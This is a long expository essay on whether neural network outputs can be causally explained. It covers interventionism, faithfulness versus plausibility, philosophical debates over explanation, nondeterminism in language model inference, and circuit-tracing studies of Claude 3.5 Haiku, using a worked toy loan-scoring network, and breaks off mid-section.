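# Can a neural network's outputs be causally explained, and what standards should explanations meet?

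## What would a precise causal explanation of an output be?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Such networks write text, recognise faces, read medical scans and score credit applications. Their developers can record every step of the arithmetic, but often cannot say in usable terms why a network gave one answer rather than another. Research on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI, and one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts of a network that produce its behaviour. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers were studying explanation long before this field existed, and they disagree with computer scientists, and with one another, about what an explanation must provide.

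### What a network computes

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero.

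A small invented network for scoring loan applications can serve as an example throughout. Its inputs are the applicant's income and debt, in tens of thousands, and it has two internal units:

h1 = max(0, income − debt)  
h2 = max(0, debt − 1)  
score = h1 − 2·h2

The output is an approval if the score is 2 or more, and otherwise a refusal. The unit h1 measures how far income exceeds debt, h2 measures debt above 10,000, and the last line subtracts twice h2 from h1 to get the score. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, h1 = 4 − 3 = 1 and h2 = 3 − 1 = 2, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3 and the output is a refusal. Computing an output from an input in this way is called a forward pass.

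Language models do the same sort of arithmetic on a far larger scale. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Most of these models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the standard design. Each layer adds to each token's list, called the residual stream, in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers so far have added. In the original transformer, the MLP computes W2·ReLU(W1·h + b1) + b2, where h is the stream, W1 and W2 are tables of weights, and b1 and b2 are constants.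 The loan network has exactly this form, but it has only two hidden units, while a language model has thousands per layer.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens is therefore 300 outputs, and a full explanation of any token picked by a random draw has to include that draw.

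Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers usually start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A programmer who decides to count large debts double can explain why in a code comment. If training had produced the 2 in the loan network, it would be there because it reduced the error on past loans. The number would look the same whether large debts really predict default or the sample of past borrowers was unrepresentative.

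### One output, a behaviour, or its origin

We can ask why a network produced a single output (why did it refuse this applicant?), why it shows a recurring behaviour (why does it refuse applicants with debts well above 10,000 unless their incomes are much higher?), or how training produced that behaviour (why did training produce a double penalty?).

Research on networks divides along similar lines. Much of it studies circuits, subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish tracing how a model reaches its decision on one query from finding the smallest set of components that can reproduce a capability across a whole dataset. Other methods attribute behaviour to examples in the training data.

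Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. We can know how the double penalty came about without knowing whether it affected a given applicant. It has no effect on anyone who owes 10,000 or less. Similarly, a circuit that accounts for a behaviour across a dataset may not be what produced the output in a particular case.

### Causes as what makes a difference

Most causal work on networks rests on interventionism, a view of causation whose best-known version was developed by the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as usual. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) state the view's core claim that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probability distribution, with every other variable held fixed. On this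 view, a causal explanation identifies the factors that would have changed the output if they had been changed.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea a mathematical form, the structural causal model. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for whatever the model omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that to intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). The three lines of the loan network form such a model, with no error terms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the same holds for any network, with the activations as the variables and the computation providing the causal links between them.

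This gives developers an advantage over medical researchers, who have to infer causes from trials and patient records. A trial can mislead because giving someone a pill may change their expectations as well as their body chemistry. Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention are meant to exclude such cases. Among other things, the intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets, and it must leave the outcome's other causes as they were. Overwriting one activation in a computer's memory meets these conditions about as well as any intervention could.

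Two interventions on the refused applicant show the method at work.

| | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network as it ran | 1 | 2 | −3 | Refusal |
| Debt set to 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Approval |
| h2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |

Lowering the debt from 3 to 1 raises the score by 6, of which 2 comes through h1 and 4 through h2. Such effects depend on the other inputs. For someone with an income of 1, the same cut in debt would raise the score by only 4, because h1 would stay at zero.

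The last row shows the difference between observing a value and setting it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Among applicants with an income of 4, h2 = 0 always goes with approval, because all those with h2 = 0 owe 10,000 or less and so have an h1 of at least 3. Yet setting h2 to 0 for the refused applicant does not produce an approval, because h1 stays at 1. Debt affects both units, which explains much of the correlation between h2 and the decision.

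Causal process theories, which rival interventionism, require something like a transfer of energy from cause to effect, so unlike interventionism they do not count omissions as causes. For example, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 has h2 = 0 and is approved. Setting h2 to 1 would lower the score from 3 to 1 and change the approval to a refusal, so on the interventionist view the inactivity of h2 is among the causes of the approval. That answer seems more useful to anyone who wants to know what would change an output, but this is a practical argument and does not settle which theory of causation is correct.

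### Three demands in one phrase

Someone who asks for a precise causal explanation of an output usually wants the explanation to be complete, true of the network, and understandable to a person. A complete explanation includes everything that made a difference to the output, and one that is true of the network names only factors that actually produced it.

Completeness can be defined strictly or loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), report that some researchers reserve the term mechanistic interpretability for explanations that trace a complete causal pathway from input to output through the network's internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a weaker test, which replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values from some baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour persists. For example, the explanation of the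 refusal might be that h2 was 2. If we hold h2 at 2 and substitute other applicants' values of h1, the score becomes h1 − 4, and the applicant is still refused unless h1 reaches 6, which requires an income 60,000 above the debt. The explanation is therefore close to complete for the refusal but badly incomplete for the score of −3. Even for the refusal it is awkward, because removing h2 altogether would not have got the applicant the loan.

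An explanation can be true of how inputs affect an output without describing the network's internal parts. For anyone who owes at least 10,000 and earns at least as much as they owe, the loan network's score equals income − 3·debt + 2. For the refused applicant, this gives the correct score, 4 − 9 + 2 = −3. Within that range, the formula correctly predicts how a change in income or debt would affect the score, so it can support a causal explanation. It is not a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't describe what the internal parts h1 and h2 did. Outside the range, the formula fails. For example, with an income of 4 and no debt, it gives 6, but the network gives 4.

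Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the network actually did, from its plausibility, or how convincing it seems to people (Jacovi and Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, 2020). Suppose the bank's letter attributes the refusal to a short employment history. Many applicants would believe this because lenders do consider employment history, but the explanation is unfaithful because the network has no input for employment. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. Language models make this danger more pressing because they write fluent accounts of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current research emphasizes the plausibility of these accounts too much and their faithfulness too little.

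Faithfulness is also much harder to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation, but they can't read off whether a short description in words fits what all those activations did together.

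The demand that a person be able to grasp the explanation can conflict with the demands that it be complete and true. For the loan network, three lines of arithmetic meet all three demands. For a language model, the complete and true account runs to billions of multiplications, and whether such a record explains anything is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Craver, a leading defender of mechanistic explanation, accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) adopts a compromise, the "minimally complete" explanation, which is as comprehensive as possible with no more information than comprehension requires. Many methods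 search for features, patterns of activation that stand for something a person can name. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns, however, that pushing such a method towards fewer and cleaner features can discard information that a faithful account needs.

### Why a network can be opaque

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. If the bank keeps its three equations secret, the network is opaque for the first reason, and publishing them would remove this opacity. For an applicant who has never seen the notation max(0, x), the network is opaque for the second reason, and a clerk could explain the notation in a few minutes.

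Neither remedy makes a large language model much easier to understand. Several companies publish their models' weights, but the models remain opaque even to the engineers who trained them. This matters for policy because a company can claim that its model is too complex to explain when it is actually keeping a secret, and a rule that requires disclosure can produce a file of numbers that no one can interpret.

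### The mechanism or the question

People still disagree about what an explanation is for. Some hold that it must report the mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are model-level (about the network itself rather than the wider system around it), ontic (describing what is really there, whether or not a listener finds it helpful), causal-mechanistic (identifying the causal process) and falsifiable (able to turn out wrong). By this standard, "h1 was 1, h2 was 2 and the score came to −3" explains the refusal, even if the applicant needs someone to teach her how to follow it.

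Others hold that an explanation must answer somebody's question. The applicant may want to know what would have got her the loan, a regulator whether the network treats similar people alike, and an engineer whether h2 is working as intended. The three equations are relevant to all of these questions, but stating them doesn't answer any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a technical version of this position, with no particular listener in mind. It asks researchers first to fix the set of causal questions that matter, and then to look for a simpler model that answers them accurately. It contrasts this with a scientific realism that aims to discover the one true algorithm inside the network. Some of the dispute may be about words. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable at all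 to different expectations about the type of explanation.

The two camps also overlap more than this suggests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, keeps their definition and adds that good explanations answer why-questions and help the listener comprehend. The camps differ mainly over what an explanation may leave out. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been 10,000 instead of 30,000. This is true of the network and answers her question, but it leaves out h1 and h2. The second camp would accept it as an explanation, while the first would call it a useful consequence of an explanation the bank has yet to give.

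## Is a complete record of the computation an explanation?

A complete record of a forward pass contains the network's weights, the input, and every activation on the way to the output. For the loan network, this record fits on a few lines. Developers could also produce one for a language model, and some philosophers hold that the record would explain the output even if nobody could follow it.

### The case that networks are already explainable

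Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that computer scientists have been inventing new definitions of explanation when philosophers of science already had several that work. They claim that four well-known accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else scientists study. The table applies each account to the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3.

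| Account | What an explanation must do | The loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Derive the event from true statements, including at least one law | The three equations and the approval rule, with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, entail a refusal |
| Inductive-statistical | Show that a statistical law and the facts make the event probable | The training method and the past loans make it probable that the outputs are accurate |
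| Causal-mechanical | Place the event among the processes and interactions that led to it | Signals pass from the inputs through h1 and h2 to the score |
| New mechanist | Identify the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, without gaps | h1 and h2 each subtract and cut off negative results, and the last step combines them |

Three of the four accounts concern the refusal. The fourth, the inductive-statistical account, instead explains why the network is usually right about borrowers, and Erasmus and colleagues use it only for that.

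None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. If we replace one law in a deduction with a hundred narrower laws that together entail it, the conclusion still follows, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. According to what Erasmus and colleagues call the indefeasibility thesis, added complexity can make an explanation worse, but it can't stop it from being an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one classification, they would list the weights, the connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output.

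Complexity does threaten understanding, they argue. To understand something, a person needs an explanation they can grasp, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may baffle a radiologist. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. The formula income − 3·debt + 2, which matches the loan network only within a certain range, is an interpretation in this sense.

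The thesis is harder to defend for a language model. The loan network needs seven operations per decision: three subtractions, one multiplication, two cut-offs at zero and a comparison with 2. In a typical small language model, nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. Attention adds more operations as the text gets longer. Someone who checked one operation per second would need about 500 years for one token and about 150,000 years for a 300-token answer.

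The indefeasibility thesis implies that the record of those 16 billion operations is an explanation of the token. The thesis seems correct as far as it goes, because a valid deduction is still valid when it is very long. But it makes every output of every working program explainable, so it can't help anyone decide which systems are safe to use or what to tell an applicant. Erasmus and colleagues accept that the thesis allows many bad explanations.

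The record also has to include the equations, because the values alone (4, 3, 1, 2, −3, refusal) don't show whether the debt mattered. With the equations, we can set the debt to 1, run the network again and get an approval. On the interventionist view, the record holds the material for a causal explanation, but someone still has to choose the interventions and carry them out. Erasmus and colleagues decline to build on Woodward's account because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a matter of an explanation's quality.

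### Páez's objections

Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that their claim is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anyone can describe them, because every output has causes. If it means a true description that someone could actually give, he thinks the claim is false.

One of Páez's reasons is that a trained network contains no laws. Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account required laws to be general, whereas weights are particular facts about one network. Páez is partly right. The equation h1 = max(0, income − debt) describes one bank's network, and Hempel did not allow laws to mention particular things. But the equation also covers every possible applicant, so it is more than a summary of past cases. Erasmus and colleagues could give up the word "law" without losing much, because the refusal would still follow from the equations and, as Páez himself notes,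 philosophers now treat Hempel's accounts as being of only historical interest.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well. This argument seems much weaker, because the engineers who run the model can read its weights from a file, even though an outsider who sees only the outputs can't work them out. He adds that each input's effect depends on all the others and so can't be stated simply. Erasmus and colleagues already concede this point, which is about understanding.

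### Does a trained network have a shorter description?

If the full record is too long to grasp, a shorter account could help. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a network's computations and activations its "ur-explanation", but argues that researchers want to explain how the network generalises to new data. A network that generalises has internal structure, which the paper equates with compressibility, meaning that the network can be described in fewer bits.

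Nobody knows how far a trained network can be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that engineers have a complete description of an image classifier and still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short set leaves out much that would improve play.

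Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because the world those networks learn about is full of arbitrary detail. Their example is that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. No principle predicts such facts, so a working model has to store them. The code that trains a network can be under 100 lines long, and they conclude that, for the moment, we best understand networks through the way they learn. But how training produced a behaviour is a separate question from why the network gave a particular output.

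Lillicrap and Kording present this as a conjecture and allow that someone may yet find compact descriptions. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes one small success. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, and by tracing its weights they found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the images rather than detecting true ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that only certain sets of weights perform well on real images, and raises the question of whether those sets share properties that would allow a more condensed description.

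The balloon argument is also about whole networks. What a model has stored about balloons probably doesn't affect its answer about a loan, so an account of one answer could be short even if no short account of the whole model exists. Attribution graphs, which map the internal steps behind a single output, depend on this being true.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Complete data may not lead anyone to a short description, even where one exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Their simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up the video game Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They then studied the chip as neuroscientists study a brain.

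First they disabled the transistors one at a time. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they aren't specific to that game, because each belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that any program can use. Other transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, a statistical test of which parts influence which, found some real connections and missed others.

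Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, sometimes saves the result, and starts again. The neuroscientific methods revealed parts of this process, including the clock signal, but nothing close to the whole.

The Donkey Kong transistor is also a problem for interventionism. Disabling a transistor is a very clean intervention, and the game would not have started without that transistor. This causal claim is true, but it explains almost nothing about how the game runs. Methods designed for neural networks may do better than methods designed for brains, but the chip was probably the easier case, because engineers built it out of parts with separate jobs and nobody arranges a trained network that way.

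### Leaving things out

The students' account of the chip barely mentions transistors. Some philosophers conclude that explaining involves omission and even a degree of falsehood. Páez follows Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik in holding that a simplified model need only be "true enough" of the system it stands for. The philosopher Will Fleisher similarly defends simplified models of opaque AI systems as idealisations of the kind scientists routinely use. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticises explanations of such systems for this inaccuracy. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes in a passage that Páez quotes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself.

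Whether an account is true enough depends on its purpose. The formula income − 3·debt + 2 gives too high a score for an applicant with an income of 4 and no debt, but the correct score also means approval, so the formula still works for a loan officer who only wants to predict decisions. For an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, the formula gives 3 and predicts approval, but the network's score is 1, which means refusal. An idealised explanation therefore has to come with a purpose and a range of inputs, and someone has to check it against the network within that range. Pragmatic theories of explanation go further and make the audience's needs part of what an explanation is.

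### Causes or mathematics?

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) objects to the causal vocabulary itself. He holds that a machine learning model is an abstract mathematical object that many different computers can run, and that such an object, strictly speaking, contains no causes. Páez similarly objects to the causal-mechanical account on the grounds that the units of a network pass numbers to one another, not physical quantities.

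Buijsman keeps statements such as "if the debt had been 1, the output would have been an approval", but treats them as statements about mathematical dependence. He finds that changes to a model can satisfy Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we remove the word "cause" from them.

The difficulty is that mathematical dependence can run both ways, whereas we explain the refusal by the debt and not the reverse. For example, given a way to measure how far apart two applicants are, software can start from an approval and work back to the most similar applicant who would get one. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model has to process the input before it reaches the output. He therefore relies on physical causation to supply the direction, which makes his account of single outputs hard to distinguish from a causal one.

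Mathematical explanation does better with general facts. Buijsman's example is a theorem that no system can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at once, except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates. If a bank's engineers keep failing to make their network meet all three definitions, the theorem explains why they fail, which no list of activations could do.

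A particular output, by contrast, is an event on a particular machine. Buijsman holds that a computer without bugs or faults gives the same answers as the abstract model, but this is not quite true of large language models.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The last layer of a language model gives each token i a score yᵢ, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how the program turns the scores into probabilities. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the standard formula:

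pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

With two tokens that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first a probability of 73%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 88%. At temperature zero the program picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same text, though in practice it often doesn't.

Computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products at a time, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.

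The changes of order come mainly from batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same answers, but a single user can't control what others ask. Many engineers blamed parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is mostly wrong. When the lab's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit.

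Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences at temperature zero. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one model that writes out long reasoning, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition in BF16 had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In a 32-bit format, both standard deviations were zero. The two models without long reasoning varied much less, by under 2 points in accuracy and roughly 100 to 200 tokens in length.

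The differences begin where two candidate words have nearly equal probabilities. At one point where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. From then on, each run was continuing a different text. Summarising these results, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

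Engineers can remove much of this variation. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that builds on this fix. The fix slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and it doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can also change when a server reuses stored results for the start of a prompt, even if it handles requests one at a time.

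A full record of the original run would still be exact, because it would contain the rounded numbers themselves. But storing billions of numbers for every token is rarely practical, so explaining an output usually means running the model again, which may produce a different output. Reproducing the original requires knowing the number format, the hardware, the batch size, what the server had stored and, if the temperature was above zero, the random draws. On the interventionist view, some of these are causes of the output. For example, if a smaller batch would have changed a word, then the other users' requests in the batch are among the causes of that word.

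*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that hardware and batching have a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. When a model gives one token a probability close to 1, an explanation can safely ignore the hardware. When two tokens are nearly tied, an account of the network's internal parts can explain why both were likely, but not why the model produced one rather than the other.

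## How much of a single output can developers trace?

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding short accounts of single outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and tests it on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. For each output, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which most nodes are features and the arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones.

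### Swapping neurons for features

Developers could trace an output to neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs, but a list of the neurons behind an answer would be hard to interpret. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

Circuit tracing replaces the neurons with a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP in the model. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

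a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))  
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output. E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly and checks which output tokens it promotes.

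The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstructions have a normalised error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer model with features. On test prompts that excluded the model's mistakes and its most confident answers, the altered model chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

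### Building and pruning the graph

An explanation of a different model isn't much use, so the researchers patch the replacement separately for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add an error node that makes up the difference. They also hold attention fixed at the original run's patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The patched version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt. The patching guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Error nodes have no incoming arrows and nobody can label them, but they show how much the explanation is missing.

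With the attention patterns fixed, the value of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight. We can do the same calculation for the refused loan applicant by treating h1 and h2 as features. The arrow from h1 to the score has a value of 1 × 1 = 1 and the arrow from h2 has a value of 2 × (−2) = −4, which add up to the score of −3.

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm ignores the signs of the arrows and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled arrows, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from the node to the output. If A is the table of scaled arrows, the table of influences is A + A² + A³ + …, with one term for each path length. In the loan network, h2 has four fifths of the influence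 on the score and h1 has one fifth. If we leave out the constant in h2, debt supplies all of h2's input and 3/7 of h1's, so its influence is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3/7, or about 0.89. Income has the remaining 0.11. A heavily pruned graph would keep only the path from debt through h2 to the score.

The default pruning settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, one prompt asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three separate features respond to different uses of the word "digital". The researchers group these three together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

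In the last step, researchers intervene in the original model by suppressing a group of features, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. They then check whether the output and the other features change as the graph predicts. The loan network shows why this step matters, since its pruned graph puts nearly all the weight on h2, yet setting h2 to 0 does not reverse the refusal.

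Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

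In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which promotes the output. The researchers then tested this account in the original model:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
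| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

Researchers found the California features by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the two-step route, because the replacement would not have produced California's capital if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

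The graph also contains direct arrows from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so there seems to be a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed in the ordinary run, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

The shortcut might also be partly an artefact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings are known, that such transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The sum matches the model's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps, and the training penalty on feature activity can encourage this. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the bias is common, direct arrows are less trustworthy than chains, which makes the Texas step more credible and the shortcut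 less so.

The group labels also omit details about individual features. One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to Texan law and government, which has little to do with this prompt. Another feature, late in the model, makes "Austin" less likely precisely when it is the probable next word. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure.

Other cases revealed steps that were harder to guess. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different second line ending in "habit", which showed that the last word depended on features active several words earlier. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

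Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, although its output when asked for its method is a description of carrying the one. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the result was 91. The graph showed the separate paths correctly but didn't predict the exact effect of disrupting one.

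### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They use the graphs to form hypotheses about the original model, and conclude that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" can describe its mechanisms faithfully.

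Holding the attention patterns fixed causes many of the failures. For example, the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The graph led back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had selected 1945, because that step happened through attention. By other means, the researchers found three features that mark correct answers and confirmed through interventions that these mattered, but they still don't know the whole mechanism.

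Unusual prompts produce large reconstruction errors. When a request for password-stealing software had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered Haiku's refusal.

A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. If this happens when the model doesn't have the answer, it may make one up. On the interventionist view, the inactivity of these features is a cause of the invented answer, just as the inactivity of h2 can be a cause of a loan approval. Because the graph omits inactive features, researchers have to guess which ones to look for.

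Ameisen and colleagues also measured how closely their replacement model matches the original when both undergo the same change. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

Labour also limits how much developers can trace. An experienced researcher can usually understand a graph's overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments, but each graph covers only one token. A 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, and most of the graphs would probably reveal little. Researchers therefore trace only the few tokens that matter most, such as the first word of a refusal.

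### Automatic labels and measured completeness

By 2026, automation had cut much of this labour. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups replicated and extended the method, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. Free software and ready-made transcoders for small open models such as Google's Gemma let outsiders draw their own graphs.

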